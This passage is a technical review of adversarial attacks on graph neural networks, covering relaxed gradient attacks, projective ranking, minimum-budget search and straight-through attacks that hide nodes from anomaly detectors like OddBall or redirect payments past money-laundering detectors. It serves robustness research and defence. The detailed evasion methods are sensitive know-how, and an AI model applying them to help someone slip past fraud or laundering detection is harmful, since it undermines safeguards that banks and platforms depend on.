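Surprisingly, PR-BCD was a weaker attack on the GAT than LR-BCD on all three graphs, by six to seven points. Every graph that LR-BCD may produce is also allowed under PR-BCD's rules, so the best unrestricted attack must do at least as well as the best restricted one. PR-BCD must therefore have missed stronger attacks that its own budget allowed, and the GAT's accuracy under PR-BCD overstated its robustness. LR-BCD's projection and final step are both plausible causes, but the experiments don't separate the possible causes. LR-BCD keeps large values intact where PR-BCD lowers all of them by μ, so its relaxed graphs may be closer to the discrete ones.

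The choice of limits also affects models trained against these attacks. In a small social network, a model trained against attacks without node limits learned to almost ignore the links, which made it robust but of little use as a graph model. A model trained with the limits still used the links. On Citeseer, Gosch and colleagues trained a network that learns how far to spread information, and it scored 73.7% on the unedited graph and 70.1% under a 25% LR-BCD attack. An ordinary GCN fell from 72.0% to 45.3%. The network's results are much better than those of Xu and colleagues, whose gains Gosch and colleagues attribute mostly to training on predicted labels for the test nodes.

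### Graph transformers and retweet trees

PR-BCD needs a model that accepts fractional links, and many newer models don't. A graph transformer lets every node exchange information with every other node, and takes in the graph's links through extra inputs such as each node's number of neighbours. One such model, Graphormer, looks up a learned vector for each whole number of neighbours, so it has no vector for 2.3 neighbours. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues blend the vectors for 2 and 3 in proportions of 0.7 and 0.3.

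Graphormer also uses the shortest distance between nodes. Foth and colleagues give a link of strength a the length 1/a, so that a weak link hardly shortens any route. If two nodes are three steps apart, a new link between them shortens their distance only once its strength exceeds 1/3. Below that, the gradient through the distance input is zero, although the gradient through the neighbour counts may still lead the attack to strengthen the link.

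They require every such substitute to match the original model exactly on discrete graphs, change continuously between them, and add little computation. Their attack samples 20 graphs from the optimised values and keeps the strongest. Because the substitute matches the original model on discrete graphs, the attack compares these candidates by their true loss.

For fake-news detection, they also changed what counts as an edit. Each graph is a tree of retweets with the news article at its root, and the model classifies the article as real or fake. The attacker can't alter existing retweets but can attach real users from other trees, with their features unchanged. This amounts to impersonating an existing user who retweets the article. The sampled graph may contain loops, which a retweet tree can't have, so the attack reduces it to a maximum spanning tree, which connects the same nodes without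 loops. This step can delete links that the attack chose, leaving part of the budget unused.

Even under these rules, changes amounting to 2% of the links could halve a transformer's accuracy, and some transformers were considerably more fragile than a GCN. When the task was classifying Reddit discussions, the gradient attack brought most models close to zero accuracy if it could change up to 80% of the links. A random search with the same number of model evaluations never worked well on this task.

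SAN was the exception on the Reddit data. It is a transformer that takes extra inputs from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph. Foth and colleagues approximated how these eigenvectors change under small edits. Their attack was weaker than reusing edits computed for a GCN, perhaps because the approximation made the gradients noisy. Direct access to a model doesn't guarantee the strongest attack if the relaxation is poor, so a tester should also try edits computed for other models.

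### Redirecting payments

Money-laundering detectors work on graphs in which accounts are nodes and each payment is a separate link. Two accounts may have dozens of payments between them, with different dates and amounts. An adjacency matrix has a single entry for each pair of accounts, so an attack on it can't alter one payment without affecting the others. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an incidence matrix, which has a row for each account and a column for each payment. Each column has −1 in the sender's row and +1 in the receiver's.

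An edit now redirects one payment to a new receiver. The attack learns a probability pⱼ of redirecting payment j and a probability Qⱼᵢ of choosing account i as the new receiver. In the relaxed matrix, the original receiver's entry becomes 1 − pⱼ, and each candidate receiver's entry becomes pⱼQⱼᵢ. If pⱼ is 0.4 and three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entries are 0.6 for the original receiver and 0.2, 0.12 and 0.08 for the candidates. The entries for each payment always add up to 1, so the attack can't create or delete a payment. The projection applies only to the pⱼ, whose sum must stay within the budget.

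The full version needs a variable for every payment-account pair, so Heijmans and colleagues adapt PR-BCD to work with a block of payments and a small set of candidate receivers for each. To build a discrete graph, they sample the payments to redirect, reject samples that exceed the budget, and sample a receiver for each redirected payment. They keep the graph on which the detector performs worst.

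The second draw adds another source of loss, because a payment that the attack is certain to redirect may be spread over ten receivers in the relaxed graph, while the real payment has to go to one. If 100 redirected payments each have a 90% chance of going to their best receiver, all of them do so in about one draw in 38,000. The stated algorithm has no counterpart to PR-BCD's top-k candidate, which here would send the k most probable payments to their most probable receivers.

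Heijmans and colleagues also penalise changes in the number of two- and three-account loops, since a bank might notice those changes. The penalty is a term in the loss with an adjustable weight, so it discourages the changes without forbidding them. On synthetic graphs with a 10% budget, a weight of 0.05 greatly reduced the change in loop counts and weakened the attack by less than one point. That attack lowered the detector's average area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well it picks out rare cases, from 99% to 80% over eleven payment patterns. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to about 88%.

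For a more realistic test on IBM's simulated bank data, they replaced the loop penalty with strict rules. The attacker may redirect only illicit payments, and only to accounts that already send or receive illicit money. Senders, amounts and dates stay the same. A redirected payment still moves money between criminal accounts, so its label remains correct. For this task, that resolves the concern about labels that led Gosch and colleagues to limit edits at each node.

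Here every candidate redirected exactly k payments, so each draw used the full budget, and the attack kept the best of 50. The random baseline followed the same rules, including keeping its best of 50, which makes the comparison fairer than the earlier one between PGD and a greedy attack. The learned attack was stronger than the baseline when the budget was at least 2% of the illicit payments, but budgets up to 5% lowered the detector's score by less than 5% in relative terms. Redirecting half of the illicit payments lowered the score by up to a fifth. After adversarial training, the same attack did about as little damage as random redirection did to the original detector.

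## Learning one ranking and cutting it at any budget: projective ranking

The attacks described so far optimise a new set of relaxed values for every graph, and usually have to start again when the budget changes. Projective ranking avoids both problems. It trains a small network to score possible new links, ranks a graph's missing links by score, and adds as many from the top of the list as the budget allows. *Projective Ranking* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and Zhang and colleagues extended it in 2022. Both papers deal with graph classification, in which the model gives a whole graph one label, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

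### From node embeddings to a ranked list

A graph classifier first computes an embedding for each node, a vector describing the node and its surroundings. It then combines the embeddings, for instance by adding them, and predicts a label from the result. To score a missing link between nodes i and j, projective ranking joins their embeddings end to end and feeds the combined vector to a two-layer network. A final function keeps the score between 0 and 1.

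The design closely resembles PGExplainer. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced that method to find the links behind a prediction. PGExplainer also scores joined pairs of embeddings and picks the top-ranked links. The attack differs in looking for missing links that change the prediction rather than existing links that preserve it.

Training adds all the missing links to the graph at once, each with its score as its strength. The attack adjusts the scoring network to reduce the sum of −log p(y) over all the wrong classes y, where p(y) is the model's probability for class y.

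With more than two classes, this loss doesn't quite match the attacker's goal. Suppose the true class has probability 0.4 and two wrong classes have 0.3 each. The model is still right, and the loss is 2.41. If the true class instead has 0.45 and the wrong classes have 0.5 and 0.05, the model is wrong, but the loss is higher, at 3.69. Training therefore favours spreading probability over all the wrong classes, although raising one of them above the true class would be enough.

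After each training round, the attack adds only the top-ranked link to each graph and measures how often the model errs. It keeps the scoring network with the highest success rate. Discrete edits therefore affect which network the attack keeps, but not the gradients used to train it. The loss also doesn't depend on the budget k, so the network learns its scores with weak versions of many links present that the finished attack won't add.

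### Nested sets of edits

The final step is top-k selection, the nearest-point rule for exactly k edits. Because the scores don't depend on k, a larger budget keeps every link chosen under a smaller one and adds the next links in the ranking. The attacker can therefore compute the embeddings for a new graph once, score and sort the missing links, and take the top k for any budget k.

A budget of at most three edits also permits one or two, so a tester can try the first link on the list, the first two, and the first three, then keep whichever set does the most damage. This takes three evaluations of the model and guards against a third link that undoes the damage from the first two.

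Nested sets have a cost when links work only in combination, as in the following example.

| Links added | Attack loss |
|---|---|
| A | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 |
| C or D alone | 0 |
| A and B | 0.4 |
| C and D | 0.9 |
| Any other pair | at most 0.3 |

The best single edit is A, and the best pair is C and D. A list that starts with A can't produce the best pair, and a list that starts with C and D achieves nothing with a budget of one, so no single order is right for both budgets, however good the scores are. Choosing the scoring network by its success at k = 1 favours a list that starts with A.

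Such pairs can arise whenever a model's output depends on a shape in the graph, such as a triangle. If nodes Y and Z are linked, adding both X–Y and X–Z completes a triangle, but adding only one does not. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) similarly notes that, when explaining a prediction, a link may matter only if another path exists to complete a cycle, so one can't just add up the links' individual contributions.

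A greedy attack also produces nested sets if it never reverses an edit. But it rescores the remaining links after each addition, so it can raise X–Z's score if adding X–Y has made X–Z more valuable. A fixed ranking gives X–Z the same score whether or not X–Y is present. Training on all the fractional links together partly compensates for this, because it can raise the scores of both links.

The list must also count each undirected link once. The 2021 version limits the number of changed matrix entries to k, but each link has two entries. If both have the same score, top-1 selection has to choose between two entries for the same link, and top-3 selection picks both entries for one link but only one for another. The scores may also differ, because the network receives hᵢ and hⱼ in a different order for each entry. The 2022 version corrects the count with a factor of one half. *A Hard Label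 Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by using variables only for entries above the diagonal and copying each change to the matching entry below.

### Does the derivation justify the training loss?

The 2021 paper justifies training on a fractional graph by treating the added links as random. Let Δ be a random set of added links, with each score giving the probability of its link. Let φ be the quantity that the attacker wants to reduce, which the paper writes as an entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The attacker would like to minimise the average of φ over all the real graphs that Δ could produce, but there are far too many of them. Jensen's inequality offers a shortcut if φ is concave, meaning that it curves downwards:

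E[φ(G + Δ)] ≤ φ(G + E[Δ]).

The right-hand side needs only one evaluation, on the average graph, which is the fractional graph used in training. Zhang and colleagues treat minimising the right-hand side as equivalent to minimising the left.

The inequality gives only an upper bound on the average, so the scores that minimize the bound may not minimize the average. The two minima would coincide if φ were concave and the scores could take any values from 0 to 1, because a concave function on that range is lowest at a corner, where every link is either fully present or absent. However, a scoring network shared by many graphs can't produce every such combination of links.

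Concavity is also doubtful. The paper relies on entropy being concave, but entropy is concave as a function of the class probabilities. The inequality averages over graphs, so φ would have to be concave in the links, which pass through several neural network layers before the entropy is computed. A graph network's construction doesn't ensure this.

The training loss makes this problem worse because −log p is convex in p. Suppose there are two classes, and adding one link raises p, the probability of the wrong class, linearly from 0.1 to 0.9. If the link has a score of 0.5, the average graph gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The real graphs give losses of 2.30 without the link and 0.11 with it, so their average loss is 1.20, well above the supposed upper bound of 0.69.

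Ying and colleagues took the same step earlier in GNNExplainer. They acknowledge that neural networks don't satisfy the assumption behind it (which they call convexity, although an upper bound requires concavity), but write that the method often finds good explanations anyway. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) repeats that assessment. Unlike the attack's stated loss, GNNExplainer's loss includes a term that pushes the values towards 0 or 1, which brings the average graph closer to a real one.

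In PGExplainer, Luo and colleagues avoid the inequality by drawing several random graphs whose link strengths can be pushed close to 0 or 1, computing the loss on each, and averaging the results. An attacker could train the ranking the same way, but this would take more evaluations. The current derivation gives a reason to try the training loss, but the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

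### Tests against greedy and learned attacks

The experiments compare projective ranking with random additions and two attacks from *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018). One of these attacks, GradArgmax, is a greedy method that computes the gradient for every pair of nodes, changes the link with the largest gradient, and repeats on the edited graph.

RL-S2V uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Each action changes one link, and the program chooses the link's two end nodes one after the other to avoid scoring every pair. After a fixed number of edits, it receives its only reward, which is +1 if the model is wrong and −1 if the model is right. Because the number of edits is part of the task, Zhang and colleagues retrain RL-S2V for each budget.

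They trained projective ranking only once, with k = 1, and took the top two or three links from the same list for the larger budgets. All the attacks could add links but not delete them. The table gives a GCN's accuracy (%) with one, two and three added links, as reported in 2021.

| Dataset (accuracy without attack) | Random | GradArgmax | RL-S2V | Projective ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES (69.17) | 64.81, 56.33, 51.23 | 64.79, 61.46, 58.13 | 58.54, 56.04, 55.42 | 52.50, 44.79, 42.92 |
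| Mutagenicity (85.25) | 80.80, 75.56, 70.75 | 68.13, 54.50, 45.50 | 71.88, 69.50, 63.75 | 67.63, 59.13, 53.63 |
| PC-3 (67.13) | 64.60, 60.10, 57.64 | 66.13, 65.38, 65.25 | 57.88, 55.88, 55.00 | 56.13, 52.13, 49.62 |
| NCI109 (76.50) | 73.83, 67.60, 63.29 | 77.00, 74.00, 71.00 | 66.00, 65.00, 64.13 | 68.38, 59.00, 56.75 |

Reusing the ranking worked well on most of these datasets. On ENZYMES, a ranking chosen for its performance with one link lowered accuracy to 42.92% when used to pick three links. RL-S2V, trained specifically for three, lowered it only to 55.42%. RL-S2V was stronger on NCI109 with a budget of one, but it hardly improved with more edits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its learning method works poorly on longer sequences of actions.

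On Mutagenicity, projective ranking was half a point stronger than GradArgmax with one link, but 4.6 points weaker with two and 8.1 points weaker with three. One would expect this pattern if rescoring after each edit helps, because a greedy attack can respond to the edits it has already made, while the fixed list was chosen only for its first entry.

Rescoring helps only if the scores are informative, and on the other three datasets GradArgmax did worse than random additions with budgets of two and three. On NCI109, the first link it added raised the model's accuracy. Dai and colleagues had already found GradArgmax weak at graph classification. They suggest that pooling the node embeddings spreads the gradient over the whole graph, so most links get similar scores. In node classification on Cora, by contrast, deleting one link with GradArgmax lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 71.3%, close to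 the 70.7% reached by exhaustive search.

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) reports that random additions, a baseline, are a very strong attack if the attacker may try enough of them. It also reports that RL-S2V needs far more queries to the model than the paper's own method. A tester who can run hundreds of evaluations per graph should at least try random sets of additions and keep the best.

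### Graph attention networks and unseen graphs

The 2022 paper adds tests on graph attention networks, where the contrast is greatest. On ENZYMES, projective ranking lowered accuracy from 65.83% to 48.75%, 39.17% and 33.13% with one, two and three links. GradArgmax changed nothing on any of these networks, because of the zero gradients described earlier.

That result is weak evidence about greedy selection, which had no scores to work with. An attention network that attends only to existing neighbours provides no gradient for links to other nodes. A tester could first restore the gradient with continuous relaxations like those in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*. Projective ranking probably avoids the problem because every candidate link already has some weight in its training graphs. A gradient attack could also avoid it by starting each relaxed value slightly above zero, as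 PR-BCD does.

These figures are for the graphs on which Zhang and colleagues trained the scoring network. That's legitimate in a white-box test, where the attacker may tune the attack to the graphs under attack. On graphs the scoring network hadn't seen, accuracy fell from 64.17% to 63.33% with one link, 52.50% with two and 45.83% with three. The first link had lowered accuracy by 17 points on the training graphs, but here it lowered it by less than one. If the unseen set contained 120 graphs, as the percentages suggest, that is a net loss of one correct prediction. Three links still lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the ranking carries over to new graphs, but a tester who wants the strongest attack should train on the graphs being tested.

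None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the selection rule. Projective ranking combines trained scores with a single top-k cut, GradArgmax combines gradients with greedy selection, and RL-S2V learns to choose links in sequence. When one attack performs better, the reason may be the scores, the selection or both. One could easily separate them by recomputing the embeddings after each added link and rerunning the same scoring network. Comparing this greedy version with the single cut would show how much the attack loses by fixing the list in advance. Similarly, choosing the scoring network by its success with three links would show how much the attack loses by training only for one.

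### Searching for the smallest budget that works

A fixed budget doesn't suit inputs that differ in robustness. With three edits, an attack may fail on one input and use two more than it needs on another. A minimum-budget attack instead looks for the smallest number of edits, k, that changes the prediction on each input. These minimums also determine the model's accuracy under attack at every k, since an input that needs four edits keeps its original prediction with three or fewer.

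Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind projective ranking, developed such an attack for individual nodes in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*. They call it MiBTack and describe it as the first of its kind for graphs, but Mu and colleagues had already minimised the number of changed links for whole-graph classification in 2021. Mu's attack uses only the predicted label. On NCI1, a collection of molecules, it changed 4.33 links on average. With a budget of 10%, it succeeded on about 92% of the graphs, compared with 75% for RL-S2V.

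Minimising the size of a relaxed vector doesn't necessarily minimise the number of edits. Mu and colleagues illustrate this with two vectors of equal Euclidean length, roughly (0.61, 0.35) and (0.5, 0.5). They make every edit with a value of at least 0.5, so the first vector produces one edit and the second produces two.

MiBTack adapts an idea from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), an image attack that shrinks its limit on perturbation size after a success and enlarges it after a failure. In MiBTack, the edits are links to and from one target node, and the budget k starts at one. In each round, MiBTack takes a gradient step on the relaxed values and subtracts the (k + 1)-th largest of them from every entry. It then clips the results to [0, 1], which normally leaves at most k entries above zero.

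For the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 with a budget of two, MiBTack subtracts 0.5 from each score and sets negative results to zero, leaving 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0. The projection of Xu and colleagues subtracted only 0.075 and left all four values positive, because it limits their sum. MiBTack limits the number of nonzero values, so converting them to whole edits can't exceed the budget. The nearest vector with two nonzero entries would keep 0.9 and 0.6 unchanged, so MiBTack's method isn't a nearest-point projection.

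MiBTack next turns every nonzero value into a whole edit and checks the model's prediction on the resulting graph. If the model is wrong, the budget falls by one or by 10%, whichever is larger, and otherwise it rises by the same rule. A budget of 5 would become 4 or 6, and a budget of 40 would become 36 or 44. The gradient still comes from the fractional graph, but the budget update depends on the model's prediction on the converted graph, so a relaxed attack that fails after conversion doesn't count as a success.

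Once the attack has succeeded, it continues for up to 800 more rounds with shrinking steps and keeps the smallest set of edits that worked. It can remove edits from the set as well as add them, so a successful set of three links needn't contain the two that failed as a pair, as it would have to under a fixed ranking. However, the attack needs a long gradient search for every node, while projective ranking needs only one sorted list.

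The starting direction also matters, because the margin loss targets the most likely wrong class, which may not be the easiest to reach. For one Cora paper, the true class had a probability of 0.857, and the two leading wrong classes had only 0.055 and 0.036. MiBTack tries one step towards each wrong class and starts with the class whose step lowers the loss most.

To test the search, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues replaced it with greedy selection. Both versions achieved the goal of changing the predictions of all 250 target nodes. The table gives the total number of edits each version made against a GCN.

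| Graph | Greedy version | MiBTack | Edits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 385 | 330 | 14% |
| Citeseer | 484 | 444 | 8% |
| Polblogs | 2,038 | 1,961 | 4% |
| Pubmed | 357 | 348 | 3% |

Searching over combinations helped on all four graphs, but usually not by much. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues single out Polblogs, a network of political blogs, as the largest improvement, and suggest that greedy errors build up when each node needs many edits. Polblogs does have the largest absolute saving for this model, but it saved a smaller share of its edits than Cora. Nodes needed nearly eight edits on average in Polblogs and only 1.3 in Cora, so if errors built up with each edit, one would expect Polblogs to save the larger share. The greedy version also rescored links as it went, so its small disadvantage doesn't show that a fixed ranking would do nearly as well.

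The size of the smallest set that MiBTack finds is only an upper limit on the number of edits a node can withstand. If the attack finds a set of three links, two might still be enough. Only a result of one edit is certain to be minimal, provided the model classified the node correctly to begin with. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues nevertheless use the size found as the node's robustness, which overstates it whenever the search misses a smaller set.

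The same error can arise from a defence that the search doesn't account for. JacGCN, for example, drops links between nodes with dissimilar features. When Zhang, Lyu and colleagues computed edits for an ordinary GCN on Cora and tested them on JacGCN, it still classified around 70% of the target nodes correctly. When they restricted the search to links that JacGCN would keep, accuracy fell sharply again with only a few more edits.

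## Optimising through the binary step: attacks on graph anomaly detectors

MiBTack tests each candidate set of edits on a real graph but computes its gradients on a fractional one. BinarizedAttack uses a real graph for both. In each iteration, it rounds stored continuous values to whole edits, measures the loss on the edited graph, and uses the gradient there to adjust the stored values. In *From Bi-Level to One-Level*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2022) compared BinarizedAttack with a greedy attack and a fully continuous one on the same task with the same budgets.

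### Hiding nodes from OddBall

A graph anomaly detector looks for nodes, such as fake accounts or fraudsters, whose connections are unusual. OddBall, one of the detectors in the study, uses two counts for each node i, the number of its neighbours, Nᵢ, and the number of links among the node and its neighbours, Eᵢ. If none of the neighbours are linked to each other, they form a star around the node and Eᵢ = Nᵢ. If all of them are linked to each other, they form a clique with the node and Eᵢ grows roughly with the square of Nᵢ. Most nodes fall between these extremes, close to a straight line on a plot of ln E against ln N. OddBall fits this line by least squares and gives high anomaly scores to nodes far from it.

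If the line predicts Êᵢ links for a node, its anomaly score is

(larger of Eᵢ and Êᵢ) / (smaller of the two) × ln(|Eᵢ − Êᵢ| + 1).

Suppose the line predicts 20 links for a node with ten neighbours. A star of that size has 10 links and scores 2 × ln 11, or 4.8, while a clique has 55 and scores 9.9. An attacker would reduce the star's score to zero by adding ten links among the centre's neighbours, if the line did not move.

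OddBall fits its line to the edited graph, so the edits move the line and this is a poisoning attack. Least squares has an exact formula, so the attacker can write the refitted line, and therefore the loss, as a function of the adjacency matrix. A single gradient then accounts for the refitting. Zhu and colleagues minimise the sum of (Eᵢ − Êᵢ)² over the target nodes, which is simpler than OddBall's score, but they report results for the true score.

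They also attack GCN-based detectors trained on labelled anomalies. A GCN's trained weights have no exact formula, so they substitute LGCN, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear steps. They estimate its weights by weighted least squares with a small penalty on large weights, which again gives a formula the attacker can differentiate.

### Greedy flips and a fractional graph

GradMaxSearch is a greedy attack that works like GradArgmax, flipping one link per gradient computation until it has made B flips, where B is the budget. It records the flipped pairs so that it never flips one twice. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes nearly the same procedure and calls it widely used. GR-BCD differs mainly in flipping a batch of links each round. GradMaxSearch takes only B optimisation steps, even if the attacker has computing time for more.

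ContinuousA treats the whole adjacency matrix as continuous and runs gradient descent until it converges. It then flips the B entries that have moved furthest from their original values. Unlike PGD, it does not project onto the budget during the descent or draw random samples at the end.

This can go wrong. In one example, two target nodes are the centres of stars, the attacker may only add links between a target's neighbours, and OddBall's line stays fixed.

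| | Large star | Small star |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 10 | 3 |
| Links present | 10 | 3 |
| Links predicted | 20 | 4 |
| Possible new links | 45 | 3 |
| Strength of each new link in the fractional solution | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Gradient descent can close both gaps exactly by spreading the missing links evenly over the possible pairs, which gives each pair a value of 0.33 in the small star and 0.22 in the large one. With a budget of three, ContinuousA then adds all three links to the small star because its values are larger. The small star goes from one link too few to two too many, and the large star doesn't change, so the sum of squared gaps rises from 101 to 104. GradMaxSearch would add all three links to the large star, where the initial gradient is ten times as large, and reduce the sum to 50.

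In this example, a large fractional value means that the fractional solution uses a lot of that link, but the link may still be a poor choice when the attacker is limited to three links.

### The straight-through gradient

BinarizedAttack gives each possible edit i a hidden value hᵢ between 0 and 1. It makes the edit (sᵢ = 1) if hᵢ is at least 0.5 and skips it (sᵢ = 0) otherwise. It then computes the loss on the resulting graph, where each link is either present or absent.

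The attack can't use ordinary gradients to improve the hidden values. Raising hᵢ from 0.20 to 0.21 doesn't change the graph, so it doesn't change the loss either. The derivative of sᵢ with respect to hᵢ is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it doesn't exist, so every hidden value would get a gradient of zero and stay where it started.

The straight-through gradient avoids this by treating that derivative as 1. The attack computes gᵢ, the slope of the attack loss with respect to sᵢ on the current binary graph, and applies it directly to hᵢ. Written for an attacker who maximises the loss, the update is

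hᵢ ← clip(hᵢ + η(gᵢ − λ)),

where η is the step size and λ is a penalty explained below.

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the straight-through estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. It notes that the estimate is biased but has the right sign for a single layer of neurons. The name now covers two methods. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes a crude version, which replaces the derivative with a constant, from an estimator derived for neurons that switch on at random. BinarizedAttack rounds at a fixed threshold, as binarized neural networks do, so it belongs with the crude version.

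If the loss is curved, the slope can have the wrong sign even with one rounding step. For the earlier edit that changes the attack loss by 0.4t − 0.6t², the slope is +0.4 when the edit is absent, although making the edit lowers the loss by 0.2. With a step size of 0.5 and no penalty, the hidden value rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, which crosses the threshold. The attack then makes the edit and measures the slope at t = 1, where it is −0.8. The hidden value drops back to 0.2, the attack removes the edit, and the cycle repeats.

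PGD settled at a fractional value of 1/3 for this edit, where the relaxed loss was misleadingly positive. BinarizedAttack doesn't settle, but it computes the true loss both with and without the edit, so the attacker can see that leaving the edit out is better.

### A penalty in place of the budget

The rounding step does not limit the number of edits. Zhu and colleagues replace the hard budget with an L1 penalty, which subtracts λ times the sum of the hidden values from the attack loss. A hidden value then rises only if the slope of the attack loss with respect to that value exceeds λ.

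The multiplier μ in PGD's budget projection has a similar effect, but PGD recalculates μ in every round so that the relaxed values fit the budget. BinarizedAttack keeps λ fixed throughout a run, so the number of edits may be above or below B. Zhu and colleagues therefore run the attack with several values of λ. Then, for each b from 1 to B, they choose the graph with the best loss among those the attack produced with b edits.

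This selection enforces the budget. It also removes the main restriction of a fixed ranking. In the earlier example with links A to D, BinarizedAttack could return link A for a budget of one, and links C and D for a budget of two, if it had tried both sets.

The attack may not try every useful combination. In the large star above, all 45 possible links have the same slope. If their hidden values also start equal, they all cross 0.5 in the same round and turn the star into a clique, so the attack never evaluates a graph with just three new links. Slightly different starting values and small steps would let the values cross 0.5 one at a time.

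### Results against OddBall

Zhu and colleagues tested the attacks on six graphs with about 1,000 to 5,200 nodes. For each graph they drew ten targets from the 50 nodes with the highest anomaly scores and repeated this five times. The attacks changed less than 2% of the links.

BinarizedAttack and GradMaxSearch both reduced the targets' mean anomaly score by up to about 90%, and ContinuousA did worse. BinarizedAttack was the strongest attack on every graph, and its lead over the greedy GradMaxSearch grew with the budget. In Zhu and colleagues' example, it outperformed GradMaxSearch by 41% when both changed 0.5% of the links.

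The lead was smaller in the earlier experiments in *BinarizedAttack* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2021). The paper gives the example of a 13.32% lead with 2.77% of the links changed, and the curves for the two attacks look close together. ContinuousA had little effect in several of those tests. The paper also follows three targets in Wikivote, a network of votes among Wikipedia users. Adding links lowered one target's score from 6.05 to 0.69, deleting links lowered another's from 8.4 to 0.29, and doing both lowered the third's from 5.34 to 0.42. Fitting OddBall's line with methods less sensitive to outliers reduced the attack's effect only slightly.

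Zhu and colleagues attribute BinarizedAttack's growing lead to greedy selection being short-sighted, which matters more when there are many edits to combine. That is plausible, but BinarizedAttack can also take far more than B gradient steps, and it chooses its final graph from many candidates by their true loss. A fairer greedy baseline would use a similar amount of computation, for instance by restarting from different first edits and keeping the best result.

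ContinuousA is also a weak representative of continuous attacks, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test PGD. ContinuousA's poor results are evidence against optimising without a budget and then taking the top B entries, but they don't show that a straight-through gradient is better than PGD.

### Results against learned detectors

For the GCN-based detectors, Zhu and colleagues planted anomalies in three graphs by linking selected nodes into cliques. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the detector ranks a random anomalous node above a random normal one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

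BinarizedAttack again did best on all three graphs. With budgets of up to about 30% of the links, AUC under BinarizedAttack was as much as 0.15 lower than under GradMaxSearch on Citeseer and about 0.08 lower on Cora. At the largest budget on Citeseer, LGCN did no better than guessing.

Edits computed for LGCN also worked on six other detectors that weren't used in the attack, though mostly at high budgets. The table gives the AUC of three of these detectors on Cora.

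| Share of links changed | GCN with class weights | GEM | GraphSMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 2–5% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 10–15% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 20–25% | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

A 25% budget is hardly a small perturbation. At that budget on Citeseer, a statistical test easily detected the change in the number of links per node, so an analyst might notice the attack. The results for budgets of 5% or less are more relevant to an attacker who needs to stay hidden, and GraphSMOTE lost almost no performance at those budgets.

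### Computing cost

BinarizedAttack counts the links among each node's neighbours using the diagonal of A³, the cube of the adjacency matrix. This is its slowest step, and the attack repeats it in every round for every penalty. GradMaxSearch needs the same calculation only B times.

Zhu and colleagues sped this up about tenfold on ca-GrQc, a graph of 5,242 physicists and their collaborations, with matrix operations that skip zeros. They also noticed that the attack mostly changes links close to its targets. On Bitcoin-Alpha, a network of traders, 94.7% of the changed links were attached directly to a target. Restricting the search to such links made the attack about twice as fast on ca-GrQc, but somewhat weaker.

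That restriction would rule out the edits in the star example, which are all between a target's neighbours. The attacker would still have useful options, because editing a link attached to the target changes both Nᵢ and Eᵢ.

### Why the attack must store unrounded values

BinarizedAttack rounds at every iteration, but small updates still add up because it rounds a copy and leaves the hidden values unrounded. If it overwrote the hidden values, rounding would erase each small gain, as it would inside PGD's loop. In the example with a slope of 0.4, the attack could then make the edit only with a step size of at least 1.25, which would flip every edit with a slope of 0.4 or more at once.

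*Attack by Unlearning* describes this failure and avoids it by rounding only once, at the end. The attack exploits privacy laws that let users have their data deleted. The attacker adds fake accounts to a graph, waits for the owner to train a model on it, and then asks the owner to delete the accounts. Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the owner uses machine unlearning, which approximately removes the accounts' influence on the model. The attacker chooses the accounts' features and links so that this removal damages the model.

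For each possible link of a fake account, the attack stores an unconstrained real number, which a sigmoid function turns into a link strength between 0 and 1. Gradient steps update the stored number. After the last step, top-k selection keeps the B strongest links of each fake account.

This prevents updates from being erased, but optimisation still computes the loss on a fractional graph, as in ContinuousA, and applies the budget only at the end. If the stored numbers start close to zero, every link starts with a strength of about 0.5. On Cora, each fake account would then start with a total link strength of around 1,400, although it can keep only five links.

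The attack is still effective. It added fake accounts equal to 5% of the nodes, with five links each. Unlearning them with a method called GIF lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.6% to 61.0% on Cora and from 73.8% to 20.7% on Citeseer. Ordinary unlearning without an attack lowered it by less than two points. We can't learn much about the final rounding from these figures, because the attack also optimises the accounts' features, which are continuous and don't need rounding. The paper doesn't compare its top-B step with another way of choosing the links.

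### Correcting the gradient over a whole flip

Hidden values don't correct the gradient's error in estimating the effect of a full flip. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found several cases of misleading gradients and interacting pairs of edits for each node in CoraML.

AtkSE, an attack by Liu and colleagues, keeps the greedy procedure but tries to improve how it scores edits. In each round it trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the unknown victim model, and shortlists the 64 edits with the largest gradients. It then sets each shortlisted link to strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, averages the gradients at these five strengths, and flips the link with the best average.

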